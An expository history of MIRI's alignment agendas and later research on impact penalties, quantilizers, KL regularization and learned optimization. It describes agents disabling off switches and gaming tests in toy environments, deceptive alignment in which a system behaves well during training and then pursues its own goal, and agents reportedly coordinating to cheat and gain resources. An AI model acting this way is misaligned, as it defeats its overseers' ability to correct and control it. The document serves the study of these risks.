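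Whether an effect is causally downstream of the goal only roughly matches whether people intend it. A badly built house might collapse after it is finished, which is a downstream effect but an unwanted one. The operators also accept some effects that aren't downstream, such as spending money on materials. Taylor and colleagues therefore also want the system to query the operators about such effects.

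### Relative reachability

Later researchers tested impact penalties on simple learning agents. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, distinguish two choices in designing such a penalty. One is the baseline, the state of the world with which to compare the actual state. The other is how to measure the deviation d between them. On each step the agent receives

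r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is its reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because it can't earn the reward otherwise. It won't break a vase just to take a slightly shorter route.

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But an agent that has broken one vase can never return, so it already pays the maximum penalty and has no reason to spare another 99. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

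d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, which is 1 if the agent is already in x and falls with the number of steps needed to get there. In a version that ignores the number of steps, R is 1 for any state the agent can reach and 0 for any other. If there are 100 states, and pushing a box sideways makes 5 of them unreachable while pushing it into a corner makes 40 unreachable, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.40.

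The choice of baseline can cause new problems. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent other people from changing anything. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Agents with this baseline and a relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt.

Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this problem but causes another, called offsetting. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as an impact. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The system with the empty house does something similar when it completes its task and then prevents the benefits.

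Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing on that step alone. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by reversing the rescue. The agent also has to predict what would happen if it did nothing from then on, or it would overlook delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on the belt.

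With this baseline, relative reachability passed the sushi test, the vase test, and a test in which the agent had to move a box without wedging it in a corner. But on a scale where 0 is the bad behaviour and 1 is the best possible, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, so those two tests mainly detect harm caused by a badly designed penalty. The box test is better evidence that a penalty can prevent harm, because the agent without one scored 0.

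Versions that penalized only losses of reachability also led the agent to disable its off switch when the baseline was a world in which it had never acted, since staying on does not put any state out of reach. Penalizing gains as well prevented this, but it discourages desirable changes. Doing nothing is sometimes an unsafe baseline. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The exact calculation covers every pair of states, which is practical only in tiny artificial worlds.

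### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measure impact by changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. They reason that spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. The goal the designers should have given the agent may well be one that such an accident affects. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one after somebody corrects it.

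The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to the reward R for the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect under the ith auxiliary function if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that function. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

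Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The strength of the penalty is λ.

Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary functions at random, so they contained no information about what people wanted. The method still worked in small grid worlds, where as few as five random functions were enough to prevent side effects. The table shows how different versions did in five tests. The version of relative reachability tested here counted only losses, compared with a baseline in which the agent never acts.

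| Agent | Keeps a crate out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Does not put a rescued vase back | Does not block a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, compared with never acting | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
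| Attainable utility, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, without planning ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, full version | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The full version compares each action with doing nothing on that step, counts gains as well as losses, and uses a model of the world to look several steps ahead. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability with the same design to pass every test too, so the results do not show that attainable utility is the better measure of deviation.

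The off switch shows why looking ahead matters. Suppose an auxiliary function gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is still running, and each step counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. An agent that disables the switch now can expect 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step and get 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, only 1 point, even though disabling it decides whether the agent keeps running. The full version predicts what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing until after the shutdown, which makes the difference very large.

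The penalty's strength, λ, still has to be set correctly. In these tests, an agent that reached its goal ended the episode and lost all its auxiliary rewards, so finishing the task was worth 1 − λ, or 0.33 when λ was 0.67. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

These methods also leave the problem of the house largely unsolved. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the reward for the task to outweigh the penalty for intended effects. That works for the omelette, because making one requires breaking eggs. But the system can finish a house without letting the family live in it. If the family's arrival counts as a change in what the system could achieve, the penalty still gives the system a reason to keep them out.

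By 2026 side effects were a practical concern, as in the intrusions by Claude models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents. They say the original requires too much calculation of auxiliary values, gives no principled way to choose λ, and guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models, and penalize an action when its scores differ from those of a cautious default. They then adjust λ after every action:

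new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here the loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm that the operators will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5 per cent and η is 1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so 19 harmless actions offset one harmful one.

In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned, and the rates of harm closely matched the targets. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm will approach the target or fall below it, even if an opponent chooses the situations. But the method depends on finding out which actions were harmful, and limiting the average rate gives little protection against a single catastrophe.

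### Why "good enough" is not enough

A system with an impact penalty can still try too hard. Taylor and colleagues imagine one that uses every resource and trick it has to keep bystanders from noticing it, because their reactions would count as impact. Modest goals don't prevent this either. A system that has to make exactly 1,000 paperclips can keep rechecking its count and sensors, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it succeeded.

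Many AI systems in 2016 were mild optimizers only because they lacked the ability to optimize harder. Designers of computer games sometimes limit how many moves ahead the machine can search, so that people have a chance of winning. This kind of limit fails if the system can acquire more computing power.

Nick Bostrom suggested having the system satisfice, an idea from Herbert Simon. A satisficing agent accepts any plan that meets some threshold, instead of looking for the best one. Suppose the task is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips, and the system accepts any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible. Bostrom acknowledged that such a plan would easily pass. The threshold doesn't limit how much a plan can do, so a plan to build another agent that maximizes might pass too.

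### Quantilizers

Taylor proposed a more precise form of mild optimization in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways to invest some money, and the one with the highest expected profit would crash the stock market. A maximizer would choose that one, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose at random among the best ten and so have a one in ten chance of causing the crash.

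This is 100 times the probability in the base distribution, and it could not have been higher. If B(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability is

Q(a) = B(a) / q for actions in the top share, and 0 for the rest

(An action on the boundary gets something in between.) Q(a) is therefore never more than B(a) / q. Now let c(a) be the harm from action a, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up all the actions gives

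Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) × c(a)

The expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the base distribution. If an action drawn from the base distribution has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most

100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1 per cent. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, or even what kinds of harm are possible.

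No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. The guarantee must hold for every possible kind of harm, including cases where only one action is harmful, so the probability of any action a can't exceed B(a) / q. Within that limit, a quantilizer maximizes expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as allowed.

Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives an intuitive reason to expect the base distribution to be fairly safe. People may forget to mention some failures when they write down a goal, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves, so the failures they leave out should be rare in their own behaviour. But the guarantee covers only hidden harms. If people's ordinary actions also have benefits that the utility function omits, a quantilizer may lose them.

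MIRI argued that quantilizers can also avoid the problem of satisficers building maximizers. People seldom hand their decisions over to a maximizer, so a base distribution drawn from people's behaviour would give doing so a very low probability. A conservative concept excludes very unusual objects in much the same way.

### Choosing the base distribution

Taylor and colleagues identify the choice of base distribution as the main difficulty. A random action from the whole distribution has to be safe, while a random action from the top share has to be good enough to do the job. For routine work, both may be possible. But suppose that only one in a billion of the plans people might propose would lead to a cure for Parkinson's disease. To have a good chance of finding one, the designers must set q to about one in a billion. If the base chance of disaster is again one in a million, the limit on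 the quantilizer's chance is

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000

which is no limit at all, since a probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee is weakest for the tasks where people most need a machine that can do better than they can.

Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated choices. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and a person takes each with a probability of 1 per cent, so the chance of a person taking all three is one in a million. If each action ranks highest when its turn comes, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all three with certainty. Choosing among complete three-step plans would limit the chance to one in 10,000, but the system would have to evaluate whole plans in advance.

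*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to a standard mathematical model of repeated decisions, under an assumption about how harms at different times combine. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so quantilizing need not be fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* nevertheless describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

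### Keeping a model near its starting point

Developers of language models use a related method. During reinforcement learning, they penalize the model for moving too far from the text predictor it started as. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model π and a starting model π₀, it is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that the trained model gives. Training then looks for the π that maximizes

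average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β again sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution. At the best π, the quantity R(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer, since otherwise π could do better by moving some probability from one answer to another. It follows that

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

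The trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. This factor has no upper limit unless the reward has one, whereas a quantilizer never multiplies a probability by more than 1/q.

Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in a million times. All the other answers earn the same number of points, but this one mistakenly earns 20 more. With β = 1, its odds become 0.000001 × e²⁰, or about 485 to 1, so the trained model gives it 99.8 per cent of the time. With β = 2, the model gives it about 2 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would give it at most once in 10,000 times, however many points it earned.

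Mistaken rewards of this kind lead to reward over-optimization, in which a model's measured reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe 2023 experiments in which Gao and colleagues measured this effect. Gao and colleagues designed a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the starting model's behaviour. They then trained models on the proxy, sometimes with a KL penalty, and measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence. The real reward roughly followed a downward-opening quadratic curve. For example, if x is the amount of optimization and the real reward is 4x − x², the reward peaks at 4 when x = 2, returns to zero at x = 4, and is negative after that. The right amount of optimization is therefore limited, as the idea of mild optimization suggests, but in practice developers can't see the real reward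 and so don't know where it peaks.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can fail even if the starting model is an excellent imitator of trusted people. Training teaches the imitator to give high probability to what those people do, but doesn't ensure that it gives negligible probability to everything they would never do, especially in unfamiliar situations.

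Their theorem concerns an idealized imitator that predicts people's behaviour by Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter explanations. One explanation is that people will continue to behave as they always have. Another is that they will do so until some event happens for the first time, and will then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Both explanations predict the same behaviour before the event, so past data cannot favour the first over the second, and the second gets less weight only because its description is longer.

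If the description is 20 bits longer, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Once the event happens, an agent can start maximizing its reward and incur a total KL penalty of at most about 20 bits, however long it continues, because each reward-maximizing action makes the imitator more confident that such actions will follow. The actual number of extra bits depends on how many are needed to describe the reward, the event and some technical details. Cohen and colleagues argue that these descriptions can be short, since the agent's goal may just be to add up its rewards, and it can wait for an event that is simple to describe.

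More training data helps very little. As the data grows, some simple events occur for the first time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

A quantilizer that chose among complete courses of action would be safer here. If the imitator gives the reward-maximizing course a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most one time in 10,000. But the trusted people would never have taken it. The remaining risk comes from the imitator's uncertainty, because the quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the imitator and not to the people.

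Cohen and colleagues also further trained the open model Mixtral-8x7B, because real language models are not ideal imitators. They found that the original model tended not to assign very low probabilities to simple behaviours, and that reinforcement learning exploited this despite the KL penalty. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that 2024 systems were too weak to show the exact failure in the theorem.

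Cohen and colleagues proposed an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what a trusted person would do, instead of guessing, much as a KWIK learner asks when its hypotheses disagree. This changes the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory this avoids the problem, because the agent can no longer exploit the imitator's uncertainty. But the ideal version would take far too much computation to run, and when they proposed it they had no practical approximation to test.

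## How the two agendas differed and what became of them

The 2014 agenda is about agents in general, while the 2016 agenda is mostly about machines that have a particular job to do. A penalty for side effects or a limit on effort suits such machines. The agendas differ in focus because of what MIRI's researchers assumed about how advanced AI would arrive.

### What each agenda took for granted

MIRI described its 2014 research as agnostic about when machines would match people at general reasoning and whether those machines would resemble the machine learning systems of the time. Deep learning then progressed so quickly that some of the researchers decided to study the possibility that similar techniques would be enough to produce general AI. MIRI's slides for an August 2016 talk by Taylor list three assumptions behind the new agenda: future AI might be substantially similar to existing machine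 learning, it might arrive within 20 years, and research on task-directed AI was useful and tractable. The researchers pictured a future system by imagining a more powerful version of an existing one.

Task-directed AI is close to what Nick Bostrom calls a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next one. Bostrom contrasts it with a sovereign, which acts on its own judgement to improve the world over the long term. A limited task can still be large, and Taylor's examples are building a million houses and curing cancer. A system would not be task-directed if it learned human values and then did whatever people would approve of after enough reflection. People would help a task-directed system by clarifying the goal and judging its plans. Taylor hoped that such systems would be enough to prevent global catastrophes, and that they wouldn't need much more computing power than less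 careful competitors.

This makes the problem of values smaller. A machine that builds houses has to know what a house is and what damage to avoid, but it doesn't have to settle what a good society would be like. Normative uncertainty, the philosophical problem in the 2014 agenda, matters much less for such a machine.

How much an AI system should do by itself was still an open question. MIRI explained that ambiguity identification, human imitation and informed oversight all gain safety by giving up some autonomy, while the other five problems in the 2016 agenda concern systems that act when nobody can supervise them. A system that only asks about unclear cases probably has too much freedom, and one that strictly imitates people probably can't run efficiently. Informed oversight lies between these extremes. MIRI hoped that a system with several of these protections would deserve much more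 confidence than a system with one, and it wanted alternatives in case some problems had no practical solution.

The two groups also wanted different kinds of assurance. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an explanation of why a system's reasoning would solve the problem it was built for, while Taylor and colleagues wanted a guarantee that after a certain period the system would make no significant mistakes. High average accuracy does not provide that guarantee. If a system has a one in a million chance of a disastrous error in each decision, and the errors are independent, it has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster in a million decisions.

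They also wanted solutions that would still work on far more capable systems. This rules out any method that depends on the system never discovering some fact or thinking of some strategy. The plan for two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid doesn't meet this standard, because it fails once either AI can see that the other is on.

Taylor and colleagues assumed powerful learning and tried to work out how to direct it. In their sandwich problem, for example, the system already has a good model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein often assumed unlimited computing power, but they didn't assume that anyone knew what good learning was. One of their problems, naturalized induction, is partly the problem of defining what it means for an agent to learn about a world that it is part of.

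### What the 2016 list kept

When MIRI released the 2016 agenda, it published a chart showing how the problems in the two lists correspond. The chart also covers *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and others. The chart has only two headings, high reliability and error tolerance, and MIRI said it shows only some of the connections.

In the chart, three topics under the 2014 agenda's first heading have no counterpart in the 2016 list: decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. MIRI planned to keep spending half its research time on the 2014 agenda, so it had not abandoned them. It loosely pairs the heading's remaining topic, realistic world-models, with generalizable environmental goals from the 2016 list and with avoiding reward hacking from *Concrete Problems*. Earlier work on world-models had mainly concerned naturalized induction,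 but MIRI now wanted to build world-models in which people could specify goals about the environment, which is closer to ontology identification.

Under error tolerance, the chart lists ambiguity identification and domesticity as shared by both agendas. Human imitation, informed oversight, conservative concepts and mild optimization are new in the 2016 agenda. Averting instrumental incentives is also unmatched in the chart, although it extends the earlier work on corrigibility. The chart omits operator modeling, multi-level world-models and normative uncertainty.

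Soares and Fallenstein put ambiguity identification under value specification, because a system that notices what its examples leave unclear can learn its goal more accurately. In the chart it is under error tolerance, because the same ability lets a system stop and consult its operators before a risky action, which limits the damage from a goal that is still wrong. Taylor and colleagues admit that the line between the two headings can be blurry, since people's values include avoiding catastrophes caused by a programmer's mistake.

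Four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* have a rough counterpart in the 2016 agenda. Reward hacking is one of them. For the other three, the chart pairs robustness to distributional change with ambiguity identification, scalable oversight with informed oversight, and avoiding negative side effects with impact measures. Neither of MIRI's lists includes the fifth problem, safe exploration, which concerns how a system that learns by trial and error can avoid disastrous actions.

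### Ratings and forecasts

In August 2016, MIRI's website published Soares's private ratings of the institute's progress, along with forecasts he had made earlier that year. His scale ran from limited through modest to sizable.

| Topic | Expected for 2015 | Rating for 2015 | Forecast for 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | modest | sizable | sizable |
| Naturalized induction | modest | sizable | sizable |
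| Decision theory | modest | modest | modest |
| Vingean reflection | modest | modest | limited |
| Error tolerance | modest | limited | modest |
| Value specification | limited | limited | modest |

Soares expected less from Vingean reflection because he doubted that there were easy results left to find before somebody made progress on logical uncertainty or decision theory. There had been no major theoretical breakthrough in the area since late 2012. He expected more from error tolerance and value specification because the new agenda was mainly about them, and MIRI had assigned people to it. The people he named were Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey.

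These are Soares's judgements of the institute he directed, on a scale he never defined, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought much less of some of the same work. They are still useful for comparing topics. His forecast for logical uncertainty came true that September, when Garrabrant and colleagues released logical induction, although MIRI already had the result when he published the forecast. Work on the new agenda went worse than he had hoped.

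### Why the 2016 agenda stalled

Taylor wrote a personal account of the agenda after she had stopped working on it. She reported slow progress. Her own work on ambiguity identification, some of it with Carey, seemed to her in retrospect like a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident of that. She and her colleagues understood many of the other problems only slightly better than before, and still vaguely.

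Part of the explanation is that the agenda got less attention than MIRI's plans implied. Taylor officially led it but spent most of the period on other things. She worked on the mathematics of logical induction and the paper about it, then on why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, then on strategy. She thought this was mostly the right choice, because she expected the other work to achieve more, but she acknowledged that it made the official story somewhat misleading.

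Taylor mainly blamed the difficulty of the problems. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but the case that a solution existed was usually thin. It consisted of a flawed method, such as using a reward signal for a goal about the world, and a vague sense that a better one must exist because people manage it somehow. Researchers on logical uncertainty had a stronger reason for hope. Even before the discovery of logical induction, they could believe that some method would give good answers in the limit and that a reasoner could trust itself to some extent. She concluded that a strong intuition that a problem is solvable is a better guide to what to work on, because even a wrong intuition of this kind comes from a definite picture of the problem that research can test.

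The problems also lacked a clear standard for a solution. Taylor wasn't sure that there was any recognizable mathematical statement of the environmental goals problem. The logical induction criterion, by contrast, specifies exactly what a market must do, so a mathematician can prove that an algorithm does it. Nobody had an equivalent criterion for a goal like making a real sandwich. Taylor, who preferred theory to experiment, found that theory alone made little progress on these problems.

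She attributed this to philosophical confusion. When she tried to imagine a proof that would justify high confidence in a solution, she couldn't say what its premises or conclusion would be. She thought translating existing ideas into mathematics would fail because the ideas themselves were confused, and she expected researchers to need quite different concepts before they could choose the right problems to formalize.

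Taylor also thought the 2016 agenda was more exposed to these difficulties than the 2014 one. It aimed to solve the whole alignment problem, including how to specify the goal, for anyone who had powerful learning systems. Research on logical uncertainty, a topic in the 2014 agenda, can make progress without specifying what goal the reasoner should have.

Her contrast fits the best results of the 2014 agenda but makes the rest of it look better than it was. Ontology identification was on the 2014 list and also lacked a clear standard, and logical counterfactuals still have no accepted definition. Progress depended more on whether somebody could state what would count as solving a problem than on which list the problem was in.

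Her remark about theory has also held up. Much of the later progress on the 2016 problems came from people outside MIRI who tested methods on working systems, including Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. on impact measures and Farquhar et al. on oversight. They settled for partial measures of success, such as whether an agent breaks a vase, instead of waiting for a complete definition.

Taylor still recommended the 2016 agenda as an introduction, but she had come to oppose working within any fixed list. She thought every agenda she knew of either included problems that were impossible as stated or ignored large parts of the subject.

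### Embedded agency and the secret research

In 2017 MIRI started several new lines of research while continuing with the 2014 agenda, according to the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described both the new research and the old. By then MIRI was calling much of the older work "embedded agency". This is the study of reasoners that have no sharp boundary with their environment, are smaller than that environment, must reason about themselves, and may have parts that work against each other.

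*Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, listed in MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), rearranged the 2014 problems around four difficulties. An agent without a sharp boundary has no clear set of actions to compare, which leads to the problems of decision theory. An agent smaller than its world can't hold a complete model of it, which leads to naturalized induction and logical uncertainty. An agent that can improve itself has to trust what it becomes, as in Vingean reflection, and Garrabrant and Demski put the problem of people trusting their machines in the same group. The fourth difficulty, which they called subsystem alignment, is that part of an agent may pursue a goal of its own. Neither agenda had an entry for it.

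The new research was more practical. Soares wrote that MIRI was building software to test its ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce a network's error. MIRI wanted a method that applied just as widely but that people could understand and direct from the start. Soares did not expect it to compete with ordinary machine learning at tasks such as recognizing cats.

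He called the purpose of all this work deconfusion, and gave the example of infinity. Someone who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of 8 + ∞ = ∞ needs better concepts, which mathematicians eventually developed. He thought people were still similarly confused about what it means to aim an AI at a goal.

MIRI kept most of the new research secret by default, so outsiders couldn't judge it. Soares reported that he had solved the original version of the problem of agents that trust their successors, and promised a paper soon, or at least eventually.

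Two years later he gave up on the main project. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He also thought the research was going too slowly to be finished before somebody built general AI.

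MIRI continued to support the 2014 agenda, which the failure did not discredit. It singled out two pieces of public work from 2020 that built on the agenda. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the division between an agent and its environment as one of several ways to describe a situation, instead of taking it as given. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for cases where none of the reasoner's hypotheses is true. A KWIK learner loses its guarantee in such cases.

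### From research to a treaty

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained why in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of his colleagues had expected, and they had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Meanwhile, politicians and the public were taking the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median forecast was that general AI was nine years away.

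MIRI had changed course before. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed a more intelligent machine would be more moral. MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003, after Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong.

Beyond doubting particular research problems, Soares and Yudkowsky now thought that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human minds first and leave the problem to the enhanced people. In 2016, MIRI had hoped that a machine with a limited task and some human help would be safe enough. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new position. According to a note in Bourgon's update, research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run, and its experience with agent foundations could help regulators set safety standards.

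The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways. Research on the 2014 problems has continued elsewhere, including Demski and colleagues' theorems on self-modification.

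By 2026 MIRI was publishing mainly on how to halt frontier AI development. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes a sample treaty that its governance researchers wrote to show that a worldwide halt is possible. They also study how countries could check one another's use of computing power, a subject of the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog*. In May 2026 MIRI (2026) stated its view that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. The 2014 agenda had listed problems to solve before anyone built such AI, and MIRI no longer expects anyone to solve them in time.

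### Goals that come from training

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's case for a halt. One of its main claims is that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Both agendas cover this risk, but they attribute it mostly to people specifying the wrong goal. Neither lists the possibility that people specify the right objective and successfully train a system on it, but the system pursues a different goal.

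In 2018, Soares returned to the example of natural selection and contraceptives, but this time concluded that the process that shapes a mind may not put its own objective into that mind at all.

Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, including Garrabrant, introduced terms for the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training itself searches through a network's possible settings for one that scores well on the base objective, which the programmers choose. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Alignment then has two parts. Outer alignment means that the base objective matches what people want, and inner alignment means that the mesa-objective matches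 the base objective.

Rewarding good behaviour in training isn't enough to secure inner alignment. On 1,000 training levels of Langosco and colleagues' coin game, an agent whose goal is to get the coin and one whose goal is to reach the right-hand end can both score 1,000, so training on the score favours neither goal.

The more dangerous possibility is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Suppose a system is trained on 100 tasks and then does another 10,000 without further training. Its goal conflicts with the base objective, and it gets 1 point by its own standards for each task where it pursues that goal. If it does so from the start, it gets at most 100 points before training replaces the goal. If it behaves as its trainers want for the first 100 tasks and pursues its own goal afterwards, it gets 10,000. A system that understood this would behave perfectly throughout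 training because, as Omohundro argued, an agent protects its goal from replacement.

The argument holds only if the system cares about what happens after training, knows that it is in training, and expects training to end. The system must also contain something like a goal and a search for ways to achieve it, and a trained network may not. The misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues produced in GPT-4o shows that training can teach a model more than intended, but not that the model was pursuing a hidden plan. GLM-5.3's occasional reasoning about how training will change future models is closer to what the argument requires.

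The omission affects the 2016 agenda most. Suppose researchers found a perfect impact measure and used it to train a house-building system. If an alarm went off in training whenever the system damaged a neighbour's house, the system might learn to avoid setting off alarms rather than to avoid causing damage. It would then still knock down a house that had no alarm, even though the impact measure was correct. The same problem could arise with any solution that consists of a better training objective, including those for human imitation and environmental goals.

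MIRI could reply that the 2014 agenda addressed this indirectly, since highly reliable agent design was meant to let designers specify the goal themselves. But the agenda has no entry on how to discover or control the goal of a system that has already been trained, and developers went on to build trained systems. Corrigibility would help whatever the source of a bad goal, but only if training had made the system corrigible.

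Two further subjects do not appear as separate problems. One is interpretability, the study of what a trained network's internal computations represent. MIRI said that informed oversight included designing more transparent systems, but Taylor and colleagues concentrated on the reports a system might give rather than on ways to inspect it directly.

The other is cooperation among AI systems against their operators. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how groups of OpenAI's agents coordinated that summer to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. The 2014 agenda's work on decision theory treats cooperation between copies as an achievement. If the copies share a goal that their operators don't, their ability to cooperate makes them harder to control.
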